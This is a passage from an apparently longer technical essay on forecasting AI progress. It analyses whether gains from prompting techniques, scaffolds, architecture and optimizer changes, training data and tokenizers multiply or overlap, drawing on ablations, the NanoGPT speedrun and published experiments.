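Lifland and colleagues also came to doubt the compute-equivalent gain itself. They wanted gains for an "average task", which they admit is not well defined. LATS had a gain of about 20 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and about 400 on HotpotQA. They used 20, but someone forecasting performance on questions like HotpotQA's could reasonably start with about 400.

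Selective publication inflates the estimates. If researchers mostly report the tests on which their technique does unusually well, a survey of papers will overstate how much the technique helps on typical tasks.

A large gain can also mean that extra compute barely improves a skill. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a score by only one point, a technique that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. If larger models do worse on a test, the gain can be infinite. Lifland and colleagues wrote in 2024, for example, that even GPT-6 would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 at tasks that require acting on the internet if only GPT-4 had internet access.

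They also suspected that the original model limits how much later techniques can add. They thought it practically impossible for such techniques to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap its gain on that task at less than 10,000. Their formula gives more than four times that for an average task. Either the average task leaves far more room for improvement than competitive programming, or M = 0.6 is too high for a model as weak as GPT-2. They recommended that future work mostly forecast test scores directly.

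### Reasoning models and the old prompts

Since then, developers have built much of what these techniques did into the models. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates the gain from this training by fitting an S-shaped curve of test scores against training compute for older GPT models, then reading off how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

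On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. A comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude suggested that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so each would be worth a factor of about 3. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models form a matched pair.

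A forecaster can't simply multiply this 10 by the old list's total, because a reasoning model already does what a chain-of-thought prompt asks for. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score by only 2.7 points over asking for the final answer alone.

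But even when the researchers asked the model for only the answer, 79 percent of its replies ran past 16 tokens, and those they examined contained reasoning. When they started the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, the gain from chain of thought was 16.0 points. Written reasoning was still valuable, but the instruction to reason added only about a sixth of that gain because the model mostly reasoned anyway. Some leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off in their flagship models, which makes the gain from the prompt even harder to define.

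The benefit was also narrower than early results suggested. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models themselves, and found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On HotpotQA, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points.

Few-shot prompting gave the largest gain in the old prompting category, but it can now reduce performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first major reasoning model, reports that solved examples in the prompt consistently make the model perform worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the desired format instead.

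Ariel and colleagues found a possible reason in a group of 29 open models. On school mathematics, five examples that showed only questions and answers lowered scores by 5.7 points on average. They also cut the share of long replies from 44 to 4 percent, which suggests that the models copied the short answers and stopped reasoning. When the researchers prevented reasoning both with and without the examples, the examples raised scores by 2.9 points. So the examples contained useful information, but they also suppressed reasoning, which was more useful. A forecast would need a negative composability exponent to represent this effect.

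Examples that include the reasoning avoid this problem, but they don't help strong models much either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that these examples mainly show the model how to format its answer, and that a prompt without examples does best in most settings.

Few-shot prompting remains useful for some other tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by about 10 points on a sarcasm recognition test. Examples tended to help most on subjective tasks and with small models.

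### Voting and verifiers

Majority voting seems to add much less to reasoning models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested a similar method, in which a second model reads several answers and picks the most consistent one. With 20 answers per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved by 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one more correct answer in 250 questions. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98 to 99.6 percent with 15 answers.

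Scores this high leave almost no room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points, four-fifths of the most it could have gained. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) separates this ceiling effect from real overlap. The experiments include two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the same parameters can be tested with and without reasoning.

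On competition mathematics, voting among eight answers added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 for those that didn't, but it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both cases. Removing the same share of errors takes about the same multiple of compute anywhere near the top of the kind of S-shaped curve used to estimate these gains. Voting therefore had roughly the same compute-equivalent gain with reasoning as without it, which fits the exponent of 0.9 that Lifland and colleagues had guessed.

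Althoubi did find one way that reasoning and voting interfere. With reasoning on, a model's wrong answers are more alike, so a wrong answer is more likely to win the vote. But reasoning also reduces the number of problems the model usually gets wrong, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Voting can still add a lot on a test with more room for improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

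Verifiers that check each step of a solution have fared worse. In the 2024 forecast, this technique had a gain of 5 on top of ordinary verification, which raised the solution-choice total from 32 to 161. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) tested such verifiers on answers from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The verifiers helped little or not at all, and often did worse than majority voting. The reasoning models judged steps better than models trained specifically to do so, which suggests that reinforcement learning had already taught them to do much of what a verifier does.

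Removing step-by-step verification from the old list would lower its combined gain from 45,500 to about 20,000 at M = 0.6, which shows how much the forecast depended on that one technique. The lower figure isn't an estimate for current models, because their other gains have changed too.

### Scaffolds and tools

The evidence on scaffolds (now often called harnesses) is more mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for different generations of Claude on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real programming problems on which researchers compare scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent, depending on the scaffold. The later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent, and some of that smaller range may come from differences between the two models rather than the scaffolds.

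In other comparisons, recent models' scores differ greatly between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test on a smaller set of these problems in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a scaffold designed for programming and 34 percent with a general-purpose one. That is a good reason to disclose the scaffold, but it doesn't show that sophisticated scaffolds add much, because a poor scaffold can lower a strong model's score even if the best scaffold barely improves on a simple one.

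Simple scaffolds do well. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program, reaches about 74 percent on *SWE-bench Verified*. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, the weaker model MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56 and 58 percent with every scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied more, and it did better with a minimal scaffold than with two elaborate ones, probably because a rigid program interferes with a model that can plan for itself.

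Scaffolds can also affect how many tokens a model uses per solved task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three. Halving the tokens per solved task is valuable, but a forecast of capability should count it only if the developer uses the saved tokens on harder work.

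Scaffold components that give a model something it lacks seem to keep more of their benefit than components that tell it how to think. *Harness Engineering* describes an experiment that measured the components of an automatically designed scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while the written instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3.

Developers can train models to use these parts too. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a co-author of the 2023 survey, predicted that developers would do this for systems in which several models work together. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes their view that many such systems rely on elaborate prompts and that this reliance is unlikely to last.

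The forecast still serves its original purpose, since someone who stole GPT-3 could still improve it with solved examples and a verifier. But a forecaster who wants to predict the next leading model can't reuse the old total. Multiplying a gain of 10 for reasoning training by a gain of 3 for chain-of-thought prompts would count much of the improvement twice. A new model can make an old technique redundant, and a running total that never falls can't reflect that, so the forecaster has to measure the techniques again on each new generation of models.

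## Whether changes to architecture and optimizers multiply

Combinations of changes to the architecture or optimizer are easier to test, because small models take little compute to train and all the changes can be compared by their effect on loss. Gundlach and colleagues measured several standard parts of the Transformer separately and then together.

### One part at a time

They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and trained it on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. They then put back one older part at a time and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached.

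Position encoding tells the model where each token stands in the text. The original Transformer of 2017 added a fixed pattern of waves to the tokens. The newer rotary encoding rotates the numbers that the attention layers compare, by an angle that depends on position. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The original Transformer normalized after each layer, while modern ones normalize before it, often with RMSNorm, which leaves out one step of the older LayerNorm. The optimizer SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter.

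| Older part | Newer part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Wave-pattern position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each layer | Normalization before each layer | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Inverse-square-root learning-rate schedule | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |

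Other researchers' estimates for some of these parts differ considerably. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate of 1.1 to 1.3 and another of 1.7. They expect the gain to depend on text length, and their own models process only 128 tokens at a time.

The joint test used a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the measured gain from the Retro to the modern Transformer was only 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

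Both products are too high by the same factor, about 2.7, because the second comparison contains the first. The 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by about 6, the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Gains from consecutive steps always multiply, so the second comparison adds no new evidence about how gains combine.

The LSTM and both Transformers used AdamW, so the experiment can't show whether the gain of 1.67 from a better optimizer multiplies with the gains from a better architecture.

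### Two ways to measure the shortfall

Gundlach and colleagues got the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 by training each design at many sizes, fitting a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and comparing the curves. They note in a footnote that comparing individual training runs instead would give 2.7 for the Retro Transformer and 5.9 for the LSTM.

| Method | Four parts: product | Four parts: measured | From the LSTM: product | From the LSTM: measured |
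|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves | 3.55 | 1.33 | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Individual runs | 3.55 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 |

The 7.8 follows from the footnote. In individual runs, going from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer gives a factor of 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2, and 3.55 × 2.2 is about 7.8. Comparing 5.9 with the published 21.7 would mix the two methods.

With individual runs, the product is only about 1.3 times too high. This comparison is fairer because the separate gains that make up the 3.55 also came from runs at a single model size. Fitted curves let each design use its best model size, but a consistent test would then need a fitted curve for every version with one older part. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run scaling experiments on each part separately.

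### Explaining the shortfall

Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with a Model T engine in a modern car implies that the newer parts reinforce each other. To explain the fitted curves, this effect would have to be very strong. Putting back only the older normalization raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 × 1.09, or about 2.0, while putting back all four older parts raises it by only 1.33. If both figures are right, a developer using the old normalization could save about a third of the compute by going back to the other three older parts as well, so at least one of the newer parts would have to harm a model with the old normalization. The individual runs don't imply this, because in them putting back the other three parts raises the compute needed by a further factor of 1.3, compared with 1.7 when measured separately.

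Uneven tuning could produce the same pattern even if the parts didn't depend on each other. The researchers tried three learning rates for each single change, and more if the best one wasn't their default. They tried eight for the Retro Transformer at each of eleven model sizes. If the versions with one older part had less suitable settings, they would look worse than they should, and the product would be too high.

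Random error could explain the smaller shortfall, in the individual runs, but probably not the larger one, in the fitted curves. The product combines five separate figures. If each were 6 percent too high, the product would be about 1.3 times what it should be, which would account for the whole shortfall in the individual runs. Uncertainty in a single figure can have about the same effect. If the gain from rotary encoding were 1.1, the lowest estimate cited, the product would drop from 3.55 to 2.7. To explain the shortfall in the fitted curves, all five figures would have to be about 22 percent too high.

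The models were also tiny. Training one took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and Olmo 3's initial pre-training took nearly 700 million times as much. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5 percent. A Transformer with 3.6 million parameters can be only about 64 numbers wide, and the table for its 50,257-token vocabulary then takes up about 3.2 million of those parameters, leaving roughly a tenth for the layers that contain the tested parts. The combined gain stayed about the same as the researchers scaled the models up to 29 million parameters, but they didn't check whether the separate gains did too.

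The experiment is decent evidence that multiplying ablation results slightly overestimates the combined gain, but weak evidence that the overestimate is as large as a factor of 2.7. A forecaster also shouldn't apply the same discount to gains that researchers measured by adding a part to an old model.

### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

A much longer series of combined changes comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The first version took 45 minutes in 2024. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025 and adds one of 6.7 seconds from October 2026, about 400 times as fast as the first version.

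More than 70 records cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun from 214 to 67.6 seconds. Most records cut it by less than 2 percent, but together they made training about three times as fast. New changes kept helping even after contributors had combined many known methods. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes until July 2025. By then the code already included rotary encoding, the new optimizer Muon, extra connections between layers and many other changes. The record then fell by another 20 percent in three months.

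Some records came only from faster software or less precise arithmetic. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the contest from 2024 to 2026, found that the estimated number of operations fell about as fast as the training time, so most of the speed-up in that period came from using less training compute.

The cuts in such a list always multiply to the total, because each compares a record with the one before it. They don't show whether each change would have made the same percentage cut on its own. Suppose a run takes 100 seconds. Change A reduces that to 80 seconds, and change B then reduces it to 76. The list will show cuts of 20 and 5 percent, but measuring how A and B interact also requires timing the original code with B alone, and that run isn't in the list.

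| Time with B alone | How A and B combine |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds | They overlap |
| 95 seconds | They multiply |
| 100 seconds | They reinforce each other |

Contestants have no reason to do that run, since it can't set a record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce 19 of the improvements, follows the same order, with the agent starting each task from the previous record's code.

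Selection also hides overlap. Contributors keep a change only if it improves the current record, so a change that does the same job as an earlier one never appears in the list. This makes it look as if nearly all changes combine.

A few records do suggest that changes interact, because they undo earlier changes. Partitioned hyperconnections, an elaborate scheme of links between layers, cut the time from 89.8 to 89.1 seconds. Four records later, a much simpler link replaced them and cut the time from 86.8 to 86.1 seconds. Contributors also merged the model's input and output vocabulary tables, then two records later separated them again for the last third of training. These examples are weak evidence, because the simpler link might have been better from the start and both records involving the vocabulary tables included other changes.

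Brunborg's own record cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a bigger improvement than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The method uses the computer's main processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens usually follow a given short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

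This sixfold gain probably wouldn't carry over to a leading model. Part of it comes from extra data, because the lookup table covers far more text than the speedrun model trains on, but a leading model already trains on trillions of tokens. The gain from the hints may also overlap with the gains from two earlier records that used tables of short token sequences. If the hints had come first, those earlier gains might have been much smaller.

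A separate track of the contest covers optimizers. Contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameters and some settings, but not the architecture. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how two coding agents worked on this for two weeks. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent had reduced the steps needed from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or by 2 percent.

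Prime Intellect later compared 18 models on the same track in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The best result was 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published scores imply that the starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600, so the changes behind the human record together reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 1.27. Because the track fixes the architecture, it can't show whether this factor would be the same for a different one.

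### Karpathy's automated search

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, reported that an AI agent had run 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up its training (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). When he applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster.

Both models came from nanochat, an open project for training small chat models. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24. It also reports that the time to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, which is a speedup of 1.12 times, or about 0.6 percent per change.

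gu-log calls the improvements additive and compares them to discount coupons that can all be used at once. But this only means that the changes still helped when combined. The agent kept improving the same code along a single path, as in the speedrun, so each change had to help on top of the earlier ones.

When an agent tries 700 changes, a few will seem to help by luck. But the agent chose these changes on a smaller model, so such luck can't account for the 11 percent improvement on the larger one. nanochat's public leaderboard has a similar safeguard, accepting a change only if it should also work at other model depths. Still, Karpathy's figure measures the 20 changes together, and a few good ones could have made up for several useless ones.

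### Well-tuned baselines

Some critics told Karpathy that the agent had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that AI laboratories have used for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the agent is far more powerful than older methods because it can write any code and learn from previous experiments. Either way, the search found an 11 percent gain even though Karpathy had already tuned nanochat carefully. If a paper reports a 10 percent gain from a new technique, ordinary tuning of the old method might therefore have achieved as much.

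Sceptics argue that many published gains disappear when the older method is tuned as carefully, and that many others don't combine. Gundlach and colleagues encountered the tuning problem with their own LSTM. They first used the dropout settings recommended in 2017. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. With those settings, the best small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, which helps little with so much web text, it reached 5.9.

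On their fitted curve for LSTMs, that difference is equivalent to roughly eight times the compute, about the same as the entire measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer (7.9 times). If they had kept the recommended settings, they would have greatly overestimated the progress since the LSTM.

The optimizer comparison also depends on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which well-tuned SGD came close to Adam on Transformers. Using that study's recommended settings, they still found a gain of 1.67 for AdamW, but they warn that better settings might shrink it. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128 (the batch size is the number of text samples used for each parameter update). Part of AdamW's value may therefore be that it's easier to use, which helps developers but doesn't count as a compute-equivalent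 gain.

The usual reply to sceptics is that laboratories test combinations before paying for a large training run. Karpathy describes a process in which agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, and he expects all the leading laboratories to adopt it. Such tests keep a laboratory from using techniques that don't work or that duplicate each other, but a forecast that counted those techniques would still overestimate the gains.

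Suppose ten papers each report a gain of 1.2x, and a laboratory finds that four of the techniques give their full gain when added to its current recipe and the other six add nothing. The laboratory's total gain is 1.2^4, or about 2.1x. An outsider who multiplied all ten published figures would have predicted about 6.2x.

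## Whether better data and better models multiply

Most tests of architectures and optimizers keep the training text fixed, but developers usually change the text and the model recipe together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. Forecasters often credit better algorithms with all the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this progress came from better data.

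Beren's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are nearly identical to those of Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection with a lot of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tests people use to compare models. Beren expects Llama 2 to do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, so the newer data might have a compute-equivalent gain below 1 on a test of such questions.

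Beren admits that he bases this view on experience and gives no detailed evidence for it. His example also mixes the quality of the data with its quantity. To settle the matter, he proposes training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Two researchers ran a larger version of this test in September 2026. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far larger web crawls and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

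The researchers trained models with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget. They ranked the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Loss on one fixed text would have been an unfair measure, because the models were trained on different texts and a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training text.

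At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP to test whether these gains depend on each other.

If recipes and data don't interact, the gap between two recipes is the same on every text collection. Checking this for two recipes and two collections takes four runs, one for each combination. The full grid contains 441 such comparisons, 36 of them independent. Testing every recipe on one collection, and every collection with one recipe, would have taken only 13 runs, but those runs couldn't show whether the recipe that wins on OpenWebText also wins on UltraFineWeb.

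The researchers fitted an additive model to the grid, treating each score as an average plus one number for the recipe and one for the data. The model explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores, and they concluded that the gains from the recipe and the data are mostly independent.

### Additive scores, overlapping gains

Their compute figures suggest a much larger interaction. Better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year and better data by a factor of 1.51, which together multiply to about 43 over six years. But when the researchers directly compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, roughly a third of that product.

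Both results can be true. Suppose that scores rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute and that the oldest combination scores 30. Gains of 3.7 for the recipe, 12 for the data and 15 for the pair then give these scores:

| | 2019 recipe | 2025 recipe | Rise from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data | 30.0 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| 2025 data | 40.8 | 41.8 | 1.0 |

The new recipe loses more than four-fifths of its benefit when the data is modern. An additive model still explains 94 percent of the variance in these four scores, because most of the variance comes from the data. Interactions that are small compared with the total variation in scores can therefore still be large compared with the gain from the recipe.

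The 88 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. An additive model of a seven-by-seven grid has 12 adjustable differences, so it would explain about 25 percent of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the unexplained 12 percent came from interactions and how much from random variation. Running each combination three times, for a total of 147 runs, would have let them estimate the noise directly.

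Random error could explain some of the gap between 43 and 15, but probably not all of it. The published range for the joint gain is a factor of 1.49 to 1.65 a year, which compounds to between 11 and 20 over six years. Even the low ends of the ranges for the two separate gains multiply to 26. If each range covers one standard deviation and the errors are independent, the gap is about 2.4 standard deviations. The researchers warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

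If the separate gains come from changing the 2019 baseline, the composability exponent is about 0.2, which indicates strong overlap. If they come from changing either the data or the recipe in a system where the other was already modern, the same shortfall in the combined gain means that data and recipes reinforce each other, as the older Transformer parts do. In both cases, multiplying the two gains would overestimate the total by a factor of nearly three.

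The division of credit is the same under either reading. When averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the gain is a factor of about 7 from data and about 2.2 from the recipe, which multiply to 15. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 72 percent of the joint gain. That share is 52 or 92 percent in the individual orders, depending on which change comes first.

This supports Beren's view for small models and easy tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may explain most progress in software. But the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later collection than OpenWebText, adds medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it did much worse on the ten tests, probably because those sources help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Tests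 of programming or law could have reversed the order.

Experiments with small models may also miss much of the benefit of better recipes. The researchers point out that many recipe changes made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. Runs of 10^19 FLOP rarely need such changes, although the researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe did become unstable on the Pile. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for larger models.

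### When there is no more text

Better methods can sometimes make up for a shortage of data. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. They measured each gain by how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

Their standard method already repeats the text, with the number of passes and the model size tuned for the best result. It reached a loss of 3.75. More passes or more parameters made the model overfit, meaning it memorized the training text and got worse at predicting new text.

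Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, a form of regularization that discourages memorizing by pulling the parameters towards zero. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the researchers estimated from a fitted curve that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. They also trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged the models' predictions. They estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17.

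| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Estimated data saving | Added by this step | Saving from the best models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes and tuned model size | 3.75 | 1 | | 1 |
| Strong regularization and larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 2.26 | 3.75 |

Ensembles therefore contribute about as much to the total of 5.17 as regularization combined with larger models. Repeating the text adds nothing directly to that total because the standard method also repeats it, but the later steps make more passes useful. For a model with 300 million parameters, regularization raised the best number of passes from 8 to 16.

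The total gain can't be divided between regularization and model size, because each makes the other more effective. Without strong regularization, ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1. With it, the fitted curve gives a reduction of about 0.3. A researcher who tested larger models before adding strong regularization would have concluded that size barely helped.

The gains from ensembles and larger models come close to multiplying. At 300 million parameters, ensembles lower the loss from 3.57 to an estimated 3.27. For infinitely large models, they lower it from 3.43 to 3.17. Based on the standard method's curve of loss against data, that method would need roughly 2.3 times as much data to achieve either reduction.

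But ensembles reach that figure only with new settings. Their members do best with twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as a single model, which makes each member overfit slightly. With the single-model settings, the estimated limit at 300 million parameters was 3.34 instead of 3.27. Keeping those settings would have hidden part of the ensemble's gain, and the two steps would have seemed to overlap.

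Kim and colleagues stress that their estimates for infinite models are rough. But the curve for single models predicted the losses of two larger models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, to within 0.01. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens also gave more than fivefold savings. The largest total without extrapolation was 3.75, from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

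A 5.17-fold data saving isn't a 5.17-fold compute-equivalent gain, because the methods that produce it use more compute. The best single regularized model used nearly five times as much training compute as the best standard one, and an ensemble multiplies that by at least the number of its members. Running an ensemble also takes more compute, but Kim and colleagues avoided most of the increase by training one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by eight others. That model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. These methods belong in a forecast for a developer who has run out of text, but one who is short of compute would do better to train on fresh text.

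### What a better tokenizer is worth

Every run in the grid of recipes and data used GPT-2's tokenizer, so the joint gain of 15 leaves out any progress in tokenizers. If a new tokenizer fits more text into each token, the developer can use the compute this saves to train a larger model or train on more text. Replacing the tokenizer also changes how numbers and rare words are divided into tokens. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which splitting numbers differently changed accuracy in mathematics by about 20 percent.

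The usual loss, which is averaged per token, can't measure these gains because it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 1,000 bits. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200. The losses per token are then 4 and 5 bits, so the second model looks worse although its predictions are just as good.

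Researchers usually correct for this by measuring bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the text. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. (An English letter takes up one byte.) But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte still favors some tokenizers before any training. When they scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens did best on English web text. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from common strings, so even a random choice of tokens tends to produce common strings.

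This head start is a real advantage in predicting text, but training should erase much of it because models soon learn which strings are common. A bigger problem for forecasters is that bits per byte is a poor predictor of how a new tokenizer affects test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. On four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, differences in bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variance in scores.

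The best tokenizer can depend even on which measure of loss is used. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed 56 runs from a 2024 study of vocabulary size. Vocabularies of about 10,000 to 48,000 tokens did best on a measure that compares each model with the plain frequencies of its tokens. On loss per character, the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000 tokens, did best at every model size.

The gain of 1.68 that Gundlach and colleagues found in the literature but left out of their totals has a different weakness. It comes from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, for which Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023) trained 24 models of 2.6 billion parameters, each with its own tokenizer. They calculated that processing a fixed set of German documents takes up to 68 percent more compute with an English tokenizer than with a multilingual one, because the English tokenizer cuts German words into more tokens.

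For English documents, Ali and colleagues found only a marginal difference. If a tenth of the training text were German and the rest English, switching to the better tokenizer would save about 6 percent of the compute. The figure of 1.68 is also based on the compute needed to process the same documents, not to reach the same performance, so it isn't a compute-equivalent gain. It is therefore a poor estimate of what better tokenizers have contributed to mostly English models.

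Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. They varied tokenization, model size and compute together in about 1,300 training runs. One comparison used the full Llama 3 tokenizer, a version with 90 percent of its vocabulary switched off, which made the tokens shorter, and a version that split text into single characters.

At 10^19 FLOP, the version with the reduced vocabulary needed about 1.3 times as much compute as the version with the full vocabulary to reach the same bits per byte, and the version with single characters needed about eight times as much. Most of the gain therefore comes from using multi-letter tokens at all, which language models did long before Llama 3. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the reduced vocabulary did very slightly better than the full one, but because its tokens are shorter, a model still needs more compute to process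 the same text.

In the same runs, the best amount of English training text was about 60 bytes per parameter, almost regardless of how many bytes each token held. A developer who switches to longer tokens but keeps the old number of tokens per parameter will therefore train on too much text for the size of the model, and the new tokenizer will seem less useful than it is.

No comparable grid crosses tokenizers with old and new model recipes. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. This isolates the tokenizer's effect but can't show how that effect would change with another architecture or dataset. Meister trained models with many of the same tokenizers on two kinds of data. Among models trained on mostly ordinary text, those whose tokenizers used their vocabulary more evenly tended to have fewer bits per byte.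 Among models trained on mathematics and code, the only significant predictor of bits per byte was how the tokenizer split numbers. But the two groups were also evaluated on different tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate an interaction between tokenizer and data.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of one, from 123 models and 54 tokenizers. The less training text a language had, the more its results depended on the tokenizer. Building the tokenizer from more text in languages with little training text made the models' predictions in those languages worse, especially when training repeated the same text.

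Meister saw a similar pattern and suggests a possible reason. When a tokenizer gives more vocabulary entries to a language with little training text, the added tokens seldom appear in training, so the model has few chances to learn what they mean. A tokenizer that saves compute in a language with plenty of text could therefore make the model worse in a language with little.

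## Gains that grow or shrink with the size of the model

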